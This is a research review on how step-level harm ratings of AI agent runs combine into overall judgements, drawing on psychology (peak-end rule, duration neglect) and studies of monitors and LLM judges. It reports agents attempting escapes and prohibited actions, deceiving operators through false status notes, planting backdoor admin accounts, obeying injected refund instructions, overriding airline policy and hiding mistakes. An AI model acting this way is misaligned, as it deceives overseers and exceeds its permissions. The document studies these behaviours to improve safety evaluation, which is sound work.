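| 1% each | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| 10% each | 44.6% | 65.1% |

The product formula overstates the risk because it counts attempts that would have come after the agent finished. With unlimited attempts, both agents in the table would escape in half of their runs. Stopping safely therefore lowers the chance of an escape even if each attempt is as risky as before.

Bouke also splits the escape hazard into the chance that the agent attempts something outside its limits and the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. In one of the evaluations Bouke examined, 23 of 25 runs by one model included a prohibited attempt, but the attempt succeeded in only 3. A low rating could therefore mean that the agent rarely makes such attempts or that the environment usually blocks them, and a developer about to move the agent to a less secure environment needs to know which.

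Few published evaluations report enough to make these calculations. Of 102 that Bouke audited, 79 didn't separate runs that used up their attempts from runs that failed. Only 20 recorded both safe stops and violations as separate outcomes, and none released all the information required for the full model. Nobody can convert a published escape rate at one time limit into a hazard per step without that information.

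### Splitting a failure budget

The upper bound is useful when an operator knows little about how failures depend on each other. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a system that monitors a deployed AI and estimates the risk from its data, its hardware and its models. They want the chance that any of these three risks exceeds its limit in the next T steps to be at most δ. Their simplest method allows each source a failure chance of δ/(3T) at each step.

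With 200 steps, three sources and a total allowance of 6%, each source gets 0.01% per step. These 600 allowances add up to 6%, so the chance of at least one failure can't exceed 6%, however the failures depend on one another. If the failures were independent, the chance would be 5.8%, close to the full allowance. If they always happened together, it would be 0.01%, and the operator would have restricted the system far more than necessary.

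The guarantee also requires estimates that are almost never too low. Banerjee and Raju subtract a margin for estimation error from every allowance, so in this example an error of 0.01 percentage points would use up the whole allowance. Doubling the number of steps halves the error the method can tolerate. An operator would need a huge amount of data to check probabilities that small.

### Evidence that the agent is misbehaving

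A rating can also express how strongly a step suggests that the agent is misbehaving, for example by deceiving its operator. The natural unit is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the step if the agent is misbehaving divided by its probability if the agent is not. Multiplying the prior odds of misbehaviour by the ratio gives the new odds. Logarithms again turn multiplication into addition, but only in this form:

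log ratio for the whole run = Σ log [P(xₜ | earlier steps, misbehaving) / P(xₜ | earlier steps, not misbehaving)].

Here xₜ is what the evaluator sees at step t, and both probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose one agent in a hundred misbehaves in this way, and an agent writes the same false claim in three status notes. A misbehaving agent is ten times as likely to make the claim, which gives a score of 1 in base-10 logarithms. But once the claim is in the first note, either kind of agent will probably copy it into the next two.

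| | Note 1 | Note 2 | Note 3 | Total | Chance of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each note rated alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 91% |
| Each note rated given the earlier ones | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9% |

Rating each note alone counts the same evidence three times. Rating steps alone can also miss evidence when two steps are suspicious only in combination, as when an agent creates a backup administrator account at step 5 and uses it at step 40. Well-behaved agents may create such accounts just as often, so step 5 scores 0. Using the account to get back in might be a hundred times as likely from a misbehaving agent, so step 40 scores 2. The total reflects the combination without anyone having to revise the rating of step 5.

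Evidence of deception can also be negative. An agent that reports its own mistake is less likely to be deceptive, so the report should lower the total. Harm is different, because a later good deed doesn't undo a leak. Routine work should get little credit, since a deceptive agent would presumably do most of it exactly as an honest one does. A hundred routine steps should barely change the total, but a judge who scores each at −0.02 will subtract 2 and cancel the evidence from step 40.

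Few raters produce likelihood ratios directly. Banerjee and Raju's system calculates a similar quantity, which they call surprise. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system, given the history, had assigned to what it then observed. Surprise adds up correctly over a run, but an unusual and innocent request also produces it, so a measure of misbehaviour has to compare the surprise expected if the agent is misbehaving with the surprise expected if it is not. An evaluator could convert suspicion scores from 1 to 5 into likelihood ratios by measuring how often each score occurs in runs by agents known to be misbehaving and in runs by other agents. If 20% of steps in the first group and 2% in the second are scored 4, the ratio for a 4 is 10. The evaluator would still have to correct for repeated evidence.

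### From the kind of rating to the rule

If judges are asked only for "the risk of this step from 1 to 10", one may rate severity and another probability, and no rule can sensibly combine their ratings. The next table lists the rule that each kind of rating supports.

| What the rating measures | Rule it supports | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, in order only | Worst grade, or the number of steps at each grade | Raters put the steps in the right order |
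| Amount of harm | Sum | A true zero, and joined harms that match the sum of their ratings |
| Expected harm | Sum | Harms that add up within a run |
| Hazard | 1 − product of (1 − hazard), or the sum of −ln(1 − hazard) | Each hazard takes the history into account |
| Chance of harm, with unknown dependence between steps | Sum, as an upper bound only | Chances that are not too low |
| Hazards of several possible endings | Bouke's formula for the chance of escape | Records of how and when each run ended |
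| Evidence of misbehaviour | Sum of log-likelihood ratios, added to the log of the prior odds | Each ratio takes the earlier evidence into account |

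## Whether steps can be rated one at a time

Adding up step ratings assumes separability, which means that if one stretch of a run is worse than another, it stays worse whatever comes before or after it. The agent that posts a phone number seems to be a counterexample, because the post is harmful only if the number came from a private file. Adding up ratings can handle this case only if each step's rating already reflects the rest of the run.

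### The reply to interaction

Kahneman and colleagues apply separability to ratings rather than to events, as in their tennis example. The ratings must therefore be "sufficient statistics", meaning that they contain everything needed to judge the episode, including any effect of events the person looks forward to or dreads. They compare this with a 1977 paper by the economists Stigler and Becker, who achieved separability by redefining outcomes to combine present and past consumption. The alternative is to keep evaluating the outcomes themselves, without adding up their values.

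When people rate their own feelings, they automatically account for earlier events, because those events affect how they feel now. A rater doesn't feel the harm of an agent's step, so they have to notice which earlier steps matter and work out their effect.

Language models can take earlier context into account when judging a later request, in at least some simple cases. *DailySafe* (2026) describes a test with 60 conversations, rather than agent runs, in which only one earlier user message varied, making the same final request either dangerous or safe. In one case, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 m and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 m or 2.00 m tall. Claude Opus 5.5 supported the user's plan in 3.3% of the dangerous trials and 73.3% of the safe ones, and GPT-6 Sol did so in 17.2% and 85.0%. A rater who saw only the final request would have to treat both versions alike.

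The reply also doesn't settle which step's rating should include the harm. Kahneman's ratings record how a moment feels, whatever caused the feeling. Suppose an agent weakens a server's password at step 3 and an intruder gets in at step 20. A rater could count the harm at step 20, when it occurs, or at step 3, which caused it. Either method gives the right total if the rater uses it throughout. But a rater who gives both steps a high rating because of the break-in counts one harm twice.

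### Read's two tests

In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) proposes two tests for when the total utility of an episode is a good enough standard for judging it.

The first is comprehensiveness, which requires the measurement to capture everything relevant about a moment. Guests asked how happy they are at a party may report only the happiness the party gives them and leave out their worry about a medical result. Patients who rated their pain during a colonoscopy may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity.

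The second is personal independence. An episode is personally independent if adding it to a life would not change any other episode, so that it would contribute the same amount to any life. Read doubts that real episodes meet this condition, and couldn't think of one that did. He still doubles up in fear when he recalls a painful colonoscopy he had as a PhD student, so its harm didn't end with the procedure. Measuring over a longer period captures more of these after-effects, but some may always be missed unless the period is the whole life.

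Agent steps can fail the first test too. A judge who is asked only about privacy may give a 0 to a step that exposes no data but takes the company's website offline. The evaluator can fix this by asking about every kind of harm, but someone then has to put all those harms on one scale.

The second test is harder to pass, even for whole tasks. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up lighting software which depends on a particular version of a graphics driver. To train a model in a later task, the agent plans to install a newer driver, which would stop the lighting software from working. The same update would be harmless on a computer without that software.

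This rules out giving each type of action a fixed score, such as 0 for updating a driver and 5 for deleting a file. It still allows adding the ratings within one run if each is made with the whole run in view, because such a rating has to be right only for that run. Read makes a similar exception for the total over an entire life. But a run isn't a whole life, and its score can miss effects that occur outside it. If an agent installs a driver that breaks software another agent needs next week, the harm falls outside the first agent's run.

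### Four hazards, separately and together

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested whether hazards in an agent's surroundings are independent of each other, a question related to whether its steps are. They took 618 tasks in simulated everyday apps, such as changing a password or sending a payment, and planted up to four hazards in each, first one at a time and then all together. The table shows the average pass rate of 16 models.

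| Hazard planted | Pass rate | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | |
| Someone without authority asks the agent to change the task | 37.7% | 31.8 |
| A record contains an instruction to do something else | 62.8% | 6.7 |
| A text asks for changes in an app the task doesn't need | 53.6% | 15.9 |
| An error leaves it unclear whether an action went through | 56.6% | 12.9 |
| All four | 31.3% | 38.2 |

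The four separate losses add up to 67.3 points, but the hazards together lower the success rate by only 38.2 points, to 31.3%. If the losses had added up in full, about 2% of tasks would have succeeded. Lia and Dipta suggest that the combined loss is smaller because the hazards often break the same tasks, and a task can fail only once.

Of the kinds of failure that occurred in runs with all four hazards, 18.9% occurred in none of the matching single-hazard runs, though Lia and Dipta treat this figure as an upper bound. Adding up measurements of each hazard alone can therefore overstate the total and still miss some kinds of failure.

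The pass rate measures task success, not harm. A run that goes wrong in two ways counts as one failure, even though two leaks can do twice the damage of one. The study's closest measure of harm is the share of runs with an irreversible effect outside the task. This share rose by 18.5 points with all four hazards present, while the increases from each hazard alone add up to 30.5 points. But this measure also records only a yes or no for each run, so it doesn't show whether amounts of harm would add up across hazards.

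### Ratings made in the light of the run so far

If a step has no fixed rating, a rater needs to see what came before it. The guard that Mou and colleagues trained reads the user's request and the agent's earlier steps before it grades the next tool call. Three other systems also score the run up to the current step.

For *JANUS*, Xiong and colleagues cut simulated runs at key decision points and had GPT-5.5 label each partial run. "Unsafe" means there is already enough evidence that the run will lead to harm, and "potential unsafe" means there is real risk but no explicit harmful intent. This produced 75,180 training examples: 34,100 safe, 18,665 unsafe and 22,415 potentially unsafe.

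The trained guard predicts how the run will continue and uses that prediction to judge the run. On one set of long tasks, 7.5% of attacks succeeded against this guard, compared with 21.1% against a version without the prediction. The rate fell to 5.3% when the guard received a summary of what actually happened next. The guard's prediction therefore gave it most of the benefit of knowing the later steps.

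In *TRACES*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) score each step by the estimated probability that the whole run will turn out unsafe, given everything up to that step. They consider labels for individual steps "conceptually incomplete" because early context can introduce a risk that appears only much later. They train their system on labels for whole runs. On the ATBench runs, its scores separated unsafe from safe runs before the runs ended much better than the best alternative (82.2 against 62.9 out of 100).

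*DreamGuard* trains its two scores, for immediate hazard and for the risk of the run so far, on different targets. In its example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and then creates a public link to it. Only the last step exposes the file. The target for immediate hazard is 1 at that step and 0 at the others. The target for the run so far is also 1 at the hazardous step, and for a step k steps earlier it is

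e^(−(k − 1)/ρ),

where ρ controls how quickly the target falls off, and steps too far back get 0. With ρ = 2, the targets are:

| Step | Immediate hazard | Risk of the run so far |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the file | 0 | 0.61 |
| Moves it to the workspace folder | 0 | 1 |
| Creates the public link | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 2.61 |

Both columns describe a single exposure, but only the scores in the first sum to that exposure. *DreamGuard* combines the immediate hazard with averages of the other score, using a rule like the one for the chance of at least one failure, rather than adding the scores over the run. It sets the level at which it pauses the agent from the highest combined score in each of a set of safe runs, so whether a safe run raises a false alarm depends on its worst step.

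On one test set, removing each score hurt the guard in a different way. Removing the immediate-hazard score cut the guard's F1 score for detecting unsafe runs from 82.9 to 52.1. Removing the other score lowered F1 only slightly, to 80.9, but raised the share of safe runs that set off an alarm from 9.8% to 24.9%.

### Counting the same risk twice

Suppose a system like *TRACES* estimates the chance that a run ends in harm as 0.1 after the first step, then 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. These add up to 2.3, which is neither a probability nor an expected number of harms. The fourth step left the estimate unchanged but still adds 0.9 to the sum. Ten more such steps would raise the sum to 11.3.

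What a step adds to the risk is the change in the estimate. If the risk before the first step was 0, the changes are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that the run ends in harm | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Increase at this step | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |

Let qₜ be the estimate after step t, and q₀ the estimate before the run starts. Every estimate between the first and the last cancels, so

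(q₁ − q₀) + (q₂ − q₁) + … + (qₙ − qₙ₋₁) = qₙ − q₀.

The labels in *JANUS* describe partial runs, so ten "unsafe" labels in a row may all refer to one danger rather than ten.

Adding the increases is correct, but with q₀ = 0 the total equals the final estimate, so the evaluator learns nothing new about the run as a whole. The increases are useful mainly for finding where the risk arose. They also leave out any risk present from the start. If an agent always leaks data on a certain task, an accurate estimate is 1 before the agent begins, and every increase is 0.

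Increases in *TRACES* scores need some extra caution. Training on unsafe runs penalizes the system if a later score doesn't exceed an earlier one by a set margin, so its scores may rise at a step where the agent did nothing risky.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured such changes directly, though for success on coding tasks rather than for harm. They restarted an agent from many points in 47 failed runs, about 331 times per run, and counted how often it succeeded. The drops in its chance of success add up to its chance at the start.

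They also asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each run. Of the 95 marked steps, 64 showed no drop in the chance of success, and only 7 of the 188 answers picked the step with the largest drop. A step without a drop can still be a mistake if the agent nearly always makes it, because the earlier chance of success already reflects it. But a judge's label and a step's contribution to the result are different quantities, and only the contributions are sure to add up to the total.

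### Dividing one harm among several steps

In the phone-number example, the agent does 8 points of harm by reading a private file and then posting a number from it. A rater who has seen the first step will probably give the second an 8. But the step that carries out a harm isn't always the one that led to it. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Shah argues that the decision caused the harm and the tool call merely carried it out.

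One way to measure a step's contribution is to change that step, leave the others as they were and see how much harm disappears. If two steps do harm only together, this method attributes all of the harm to each. Suppose an agent reads private data in one step and posts it in another, causing a leak rated 8. Changing either step prevents the leak, so both get an 8. If we instead rate each step with the other made harmless, both get a 0.

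The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids both results. It assigns each step the average harm that step adds to the ones before it, taken over every possible order of the steps. Reading adds 0 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, as does posting, so each gets 4.

| Method | Reading the file | Posting the number | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step with the other harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
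| Each step with the other as it was | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| All the harm to the last step | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Shah tested the method on an artificial run in which the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third, irrelevant step about 0. The sum was 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91. The total is below 1 because there was a 9% chance that both steps would go wrong again if the agent repeated them. Changing one step at a time gave effects that added up to more than the correct total.

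The same problem arises in dividing blame among several agents. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) notes that blaming each agent for the loss it could have prevented alone may assign more blame than the total loss. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) states three requirements that only the Shapley value meets. The shares must add up to the total, agents in equivalent positions must get equal shares, and an agent that contributes more to every group must not get a smaller share. Adding up step ratings requires at least the first of these.

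Harms with more than one sufficient cause raise the opposite problem. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses two fires, lit by different people, that merge and destroy property. If either fire alone would have destroyed it, the damage would have happened without the other, so a test that blames only necessary causes clears both people. The agent that leaks the same password twice is a similar case. If either leak alone does 6 points of harm and both together also do 6, the Shapley value gives each leak 3. A rater who goes through the run in order would give the first leak 6 and the second 0.

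Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, show that one can divide damage by degree of misconduct instead of by causation. The agent was allowed to read the private file, so on this basis the post would get all 8 points.

How the harm is divided among steps doesn't affect a plain sum, as long as the shares add up to 8, but it does affect the worst-step rule. If the evaluator split the harm equally among ten steps, the worst step would score only 0.8 and the run might pass. The division also matters if the evaluator converts the ratings before adding them. With squared ratings, a 0-8 split gives 64 and a 4-4 split gives 32. Anyone who uses either method should therefore assign all of a joint harm to one step, or rate the combination as a single event.

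### Repairs and milder harms

Adding up ratings is also difficult when a step undoes earlier damage. If the scale starts at 0, a repair can't lower the total. Negative ratings would allow that, but they may also let useful work offset a leak.

One solution is to track the harm that remains after each step and rate the step by how much it changes that amount. The table shows three possible next steps for the agent that published a customer file, a harm of 8.

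| Next step | Remaining harm | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the public page down | 6 | −2 |
| Writes an unrelated report | 8 | 0 |
| Writes a misleading status note | 12 | +4 |

Taking the page down is a repair, because it leaves less harm than if the agent had stopped just before that step. The misleading note does further harm, though less than the leak. If a rater who saw each step alone gave both a 4, the two runs would get equal credit under the mean and the peak-end average, although only the agent that took the page down limited the damage.

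Some steps only look like repairs. Suppose an agent wrongly emails data outside the company, then deletes its copy of the email. The recipient still has the data, and the deletion may even make matters worse because it hides the mistake from the operator.

Negative ratings of this kind don't let useful work offset a leak, because a repair can cancel no more than the harm it repairs. *ProCredit* (2026) and *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) score steps the same way to train agents, but with progress on a task in place of harm. A step that undoes progress loses credit and a step that changes nothing gets none, so an agent can't raise its total by breaking something and then restoring it.

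If the scale must start at 0, the evaluator can instead wait until the run is over and lower the rating of the original harm. The leak then gets a 6 and the takedown a 0. The sum is still 6, as it was with the negative rating, but the maximum falls from 8 to 6. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent ever did something disqualifying should therefore leave the leak at 8.

Under either method, an agent that deletes a folder and fully restores it gets the same total as one that never touched the folder. That may be too generous if nobody could work while the folder was missing. The evaluator can record the lost working time as a separate harm, which restoring the folder doesn't cancel.

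Repairs can also do damage. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines recovery as moving from a harmful state to a safe one. In one of its examples, an agent has installed a malicious update and could disconnect the computer, restore a backup or wipe the disk. Wiping the disk is the most thorough option, but it could destroy the user's work.

They collected 1,130 comparisons between written recovery plans, and people tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. Two people rated the same pair of plans in 130 cases, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The raters were choosing the better plan, not estimating how much harm would remain. They might agree more on that estimate, but an evaluator should check whether they do before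 giving credit for repairs.

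## Whether overall judgements go wrong

If the last step of a run only adds harm, it is a mistake to judge a run with step ratings of 2-5-8-4 less harmful than the same run stopped at 2-5-8. In several kinds of psychology experiment, people have made the same mistake about pain, which is the main reason to distrust overall judgements. It is less clear whether language-model judges also make it, because published tests mostly cover other errors.

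### Lists, films and cold water

The two series come from an experiment by Varey and Kahneman, whose participants were much like someone reading a list of step ratings. They saw discomfort ratings from 0 to 10 that another person had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to a loud drill. They then judged how bad the whole episode was. The episodes lasted 15 to 35 minutes. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) reports that the peak-end rule explained 94% of the variation in these judgements, and the episode's length explained only another 3%. People judged 2-5-8-4 less unpleasant than 2-5-8. They didn't have to notice or remember any pain, so the error must have come from how they combined the ratings.

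In later experiments, people judged their own experiences. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students short plotless film clips, such as an amputation or penguins diving off a glacier. Each clip had a long version and a short one about a third as long. The students moved a knob to show how they felt from moment to moment, then rated the clip as a whole. Tripling the length of the pleasant clips raised their average rating only from 49.7 to 52.9 out of 100. Longer unpleasant clips got worse ratings, but only because discomfort tended to rise as they went on. With the average of the peak and final moment-to-moment ratings held constant, the correlation between length and overall rating was 0.06 for pleasant clips and −0.02 for unpleasant ones.

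Patients at a Toronto hospital reported their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and gave the procedure an overall rating afterwards. Kahneman and colleagues report that the overall ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of peak and final pain (the peak-end average), and 0.03 with the length of the procedure, which averaged 23 minutes but varied widely. The doctors' ratings of each patient's discomfort followed the same pattern. Their ratings are relevant to agent runs because an evaluator also judges harm that falls on someone else.

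In a second colonoscopy study, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in a randomly chosen half of the 682 patients. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than the minutes before it. Patients who had the longer procedure rated it significantly better than the other patients rated theirs.

The cold-water experiment in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* tested choices as well as ratings. Thirty-two students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most still found painful. When the experimenter asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 (69%) chose the longer one. On average they judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but their judgement of duration had little to do with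 their choice.

The peak-end rule also predicts who chose the longer trial. For 21 of the students, pain fell by at least two points on a 14-point scale during the extra half-minute, and 17 of them chose the longer trial. The other 11 felt little or no improvement, and only 5 of them chose it. In a repeat of the experiment without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 people preferred the longer trial.

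Kahneman and his co-authors call this choice a mistake. Nobody mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and the researchers doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water after 60 seconds if offered a dry towel instead.

The order of the pain matters too. In *Combining Experiences Over Time* (Ariely, 1998), 20 people felt heat on the forearm in patterns that came in mirror-image pairs. Both patterns in a pair delivered the same total heat, but one ended hot and the other ended cooler. People rated the patterns with hot endings about 10 points worse, which is about one standard deviation. This isn't a perfect test of whether order changes the overall judgement when the ratings are equal, because people may adapt to heat or become more sensitive to it, so equal heat doesn't guarantee equal pain.

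Ariely also found that length sometimes matters. People rated a changing pattern of heat about 3.4 points worse when it lasted 14 seconds instead of 10, with the heat changing at the same speed. Extending a constant temperature made no clear difference, except at the lowest temperature, which some people didn't find painful until it had lasted a while.

### When people do count duration

Some of this neglect may come from how people interpret the question. In *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2000) imagine a colleague asking about your trip to the Grand Canyon. If you spent two weeks there and each day was only slightly better than average, it would be misleading to answer "wonderful" just because the trip was long. The colleague wants to know what a visit is like and will decide separately how long to stay. People who rate an unpleasant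 episode "overall" may interpret the question the same way.

To test this, Ariely and Loewenstein played people 27 annoying sounds that differed in loudness, pattern and length (10, 15 or 22.5 seconds). They ran four experiments with the same sounds but different ways of judging them. The table shows how much weight people gave to the loudest moment, the ending and the length, where 0 means no effect.

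| How people judged each sound | Peak | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated it alone | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Named a price for hearing it again | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Rated it against a standard sound | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Chose between it and the standard sound | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Length had more than twice as much effect when people had to make a decision or a comparison. A judge who reads one agent run and gives it a score is doing the task in the first row, where length had the least effect.

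Ariely and Loewenstein also show that preferring the longer of two painful episodes doesn't prove that someone ignored its length. Suppose a person adds up all the pain ratings, then adds the change between the last two. The series 2-5-8 scores 15 + 3 = 18, and 2-5-8-4 scores 19 − 4 = 15. The longer series seems less bad to this person because they give weight to the improvement at the end, even though they count every moment. If a model judge made the same error, telling it to count all the harmful steps might not correct it.

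The two sides later wrote a paper together, *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein, 2000). They agree that people remember salient moments rather than replaying the whole episode, and that people often neglect duration but take it into account when something draws their attention to it. They also agree that it is sometimes right to leave duration out, for example when answering "How painful was your colonoscopy?", which is a question about the worst moment.

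Kahneman still disagrees with Ariely and Loewenstein about how often neglecting duration leads to bad decisions. Kahneman thinks it happens often, because people usually judge events one at a time, whereas an experiment with many sounds of different lengths makes length hard to miss. Ariely and Loewenstein think it is rare, because people usually know how long an experience will last or can decide when to stop. They also question the colonoscopy results, because most of the patients had received drugs, some of which can distort the sense of time. Kahneman replies that the patients rated their pain every minute and that the doctors, who had taken no drugs, also ignored duration.

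The error nearly disappears when people see both options together. Kahneman and colleagues asked people to choose between written profiles of a short painful trial and a longer one with all the same pain plus more. People almost always avoided the longer trial. When they judged such profiles one by one, most followed the peak-end rule and rated the longer one less bad. Kahneman and colleagues report this result in a single sentence about unpublished experiments, so its exact size is unknown, but it fits Ariely and Loewenstein's data, in which people gave length more weight when making comparisons.

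### Which departures are errors when an agent does the harm

Monotonicity in extension is the rule that judges have the strongest reason to follow. Breaking it can be reasonable for pain. Ariely and Loewenstein point out that a longer colonoscopy with a gentler ending may be worth having if the patient remembers it more kindly or dreads the next one less. This doesn't apply to a data leak, because customers whose records an agent has emailed to a stranger are no better off if the agent's next action is only mildly harmful. People also tend to accept the rule once they see the two options side by side.

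People don't generally accept additivity, the rule that an overall judgement should equal the sum of its parts, even after someone has explained it. Ariely and Loewenstein note that people who break a rule such as "choose the option that is better in every respect" usually want to correct themselves, but people whose overall judgement differs from the sum usually do not. For agents, a total that differs from the sum can also be justified, as when a second leak of the same password does little further damage.

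A judge who gives the same score to one leaked record and to a hundred may only have misread the question. "The harm of this run" could mean the total damage or the worst action, so some apparent errors may be reasonable answers to a vague prompt. Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how bad it was on average. For an agent run, one could ask the judge separately how many steps were harmful and how bad they were on average.

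Whether the order of the ratings should affect the overall judgement depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the ratings already account for earlier steps and the question is how much damage the run did, runs rated 2-5-8 and 8-5-2 are equally bad, and a judge who prefers the second is judging the way Ariely's participants did. If the question is what the agent is likely to do next, a run that gets steadily worse may reasonably cause more concern.

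The last step deserves extra weight only if it is a real ending. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment in which strangers talked to each other for several hours. How people felt during the final conversation strongly predicted how they judged the relationship if they thought it was over, but not if they expected to meet again. Many agent runs stop because they reach a time limit, and the last step of such a run may be no more informative than any other.

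### What model judges get wrong

A judge can fail to notice a harmful step, or notice it and give it the wrong weight. The experiment with rated series isolates weighting errors, because the participants could see all the ratings. Most of the evidence on model judges concerns failures to notice, which would occur even if a judge perfectly combined everything it noticed.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents through 2,160 customer-service conversations in tau2-bench, a test set with simulated airline and shop customers. GPT-4.1 mini, a small, older model, read each transcript and judged whether the agent had succeeded. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But its verdicts matched the test set's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, only 56.2% of the time.

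The judge's errors were mostly wrong passes. It passed 92.3% of the runs that failed under the test set's scoring. Two people also labelled 120 of the runs. Using their labels, Im estimates that, on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, the judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all runs and wrongly failed 1.8%.

In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent made a database change it should not have made. In one, a customer asked to cancel a booking that the airline's policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run. The polite ending seems to have led the judge to overlook the bad step, but Im didn't vary the endings, so it may have had nothing to do with the verdict.

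Length limits might also have caused these errors. In the main experiment, the judge saw at most 600 characters of each tool result, and the software cut the middle out of transcripts longer than 12,000 characters. Im therefore repeated the test on the labelled runs with the full text. The next table shows the results for two of the judge models and for a simple program that compared whether a task required a change with whether the agent made one.

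| Judge | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple program | 0 | 2 |

The full text made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 mini. The policy document made the stronger model much stricter, but not better at telling good runs from bad ones. The simple program caught every forbidden change because it checked the one relevant fact. But it can't judge the content of a change, and it missed 29 of the 53 runs in which the human labellers thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data.

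Cutting the transcripts doesn't explain Im's results, but it could make a careful judge violate monotonicity in extension. Suppose the software keeps the first and last 6,000 characters, and the agent leaks a file 9,000 characters into a 12,000-character transcript. The judge sees the whole transcript, including the leak. If the agent then continues for another 6,000 characters, the software removes characters 6,001 to 12,000, and the leak with them. The verdict could improve even if the extra steps are harmful.

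Missing text can also make a model too strict. In Im's study, a safeguard checked each proposed change against a digest containing only the first 800 characters of each message. It repeatedly rejected a valid change to an order and finally blocked it, because the order's status appeared at character 950.

Model judges also make mistakes on web agent runs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) had them read records of 292 runs that experts had already labelled. General language models were good at spotting needless repetition, with F1 scores of 84 to 90 out of 100, but poor at spotting unintended side effects, with scores of 27 to 34. Only 19 of the runs had side effects, so the side-effect scores are imprecise. The judges also saw only the final page, without screenshots, and an earlier side effect may not have been visible there.

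### Earlier scores and separate questions

Step ratings can also influence each other. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version of the prompt, they told the models that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. They picked that score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text.

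Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw this prompt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it accepted fell by 22 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies on one combination of model and task. Neither asking the model to reason step by step nor warning it to ignore the earlier score reduced the shift. Because the earlier score always came with an attempt number, the experiment can't separate their effects.

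None of these texts was an agent run, but the same problem could easily arise when a model rates steps in order. To rate step 12, a judge needs to know what the agent did in steps 1 to 11, but not how those steps were scored. If the judge can see the earlier scores, one mistaken rating may influence the next several, and adding up the ratings would then count the mistake repeatedly. An overall judgement also isn't an independent check on the step ratings if the judge has already seen them.

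Psychologists have a similar concern about raters who score several qualities at once, because a strong impression of one quality can affect the scores for the others (the halo effect). In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three language models grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts, both one criterion at a time and on all the criteria at once. Their main conclusions were the same with both methods. This is only indirect evidence about agent runs, because a criterion isn't a step and the judges read the same text either way.

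The judges also made the same mistakes, which is more worrying for evaluators. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of written answers. The language models gave the same wrong answers 96.0% of the time, compared with about half the time if their errors had been independent. If this also holds for agent runs, asking several models to judge a run may not help much, because they may all miss the same harmful step.

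### The appended-step test

No published study appears to have directly tested whether model judges follow the peak-end rule or neglect length when they score agent runs. *Alignment in Time* (2026) applies the rule to how users remember agents. It proposes that agents with limited computing power should concentrate on recovering from their worst moments and finishing well. If that works, users' impressions of an agent may improve more than its total harm falls.

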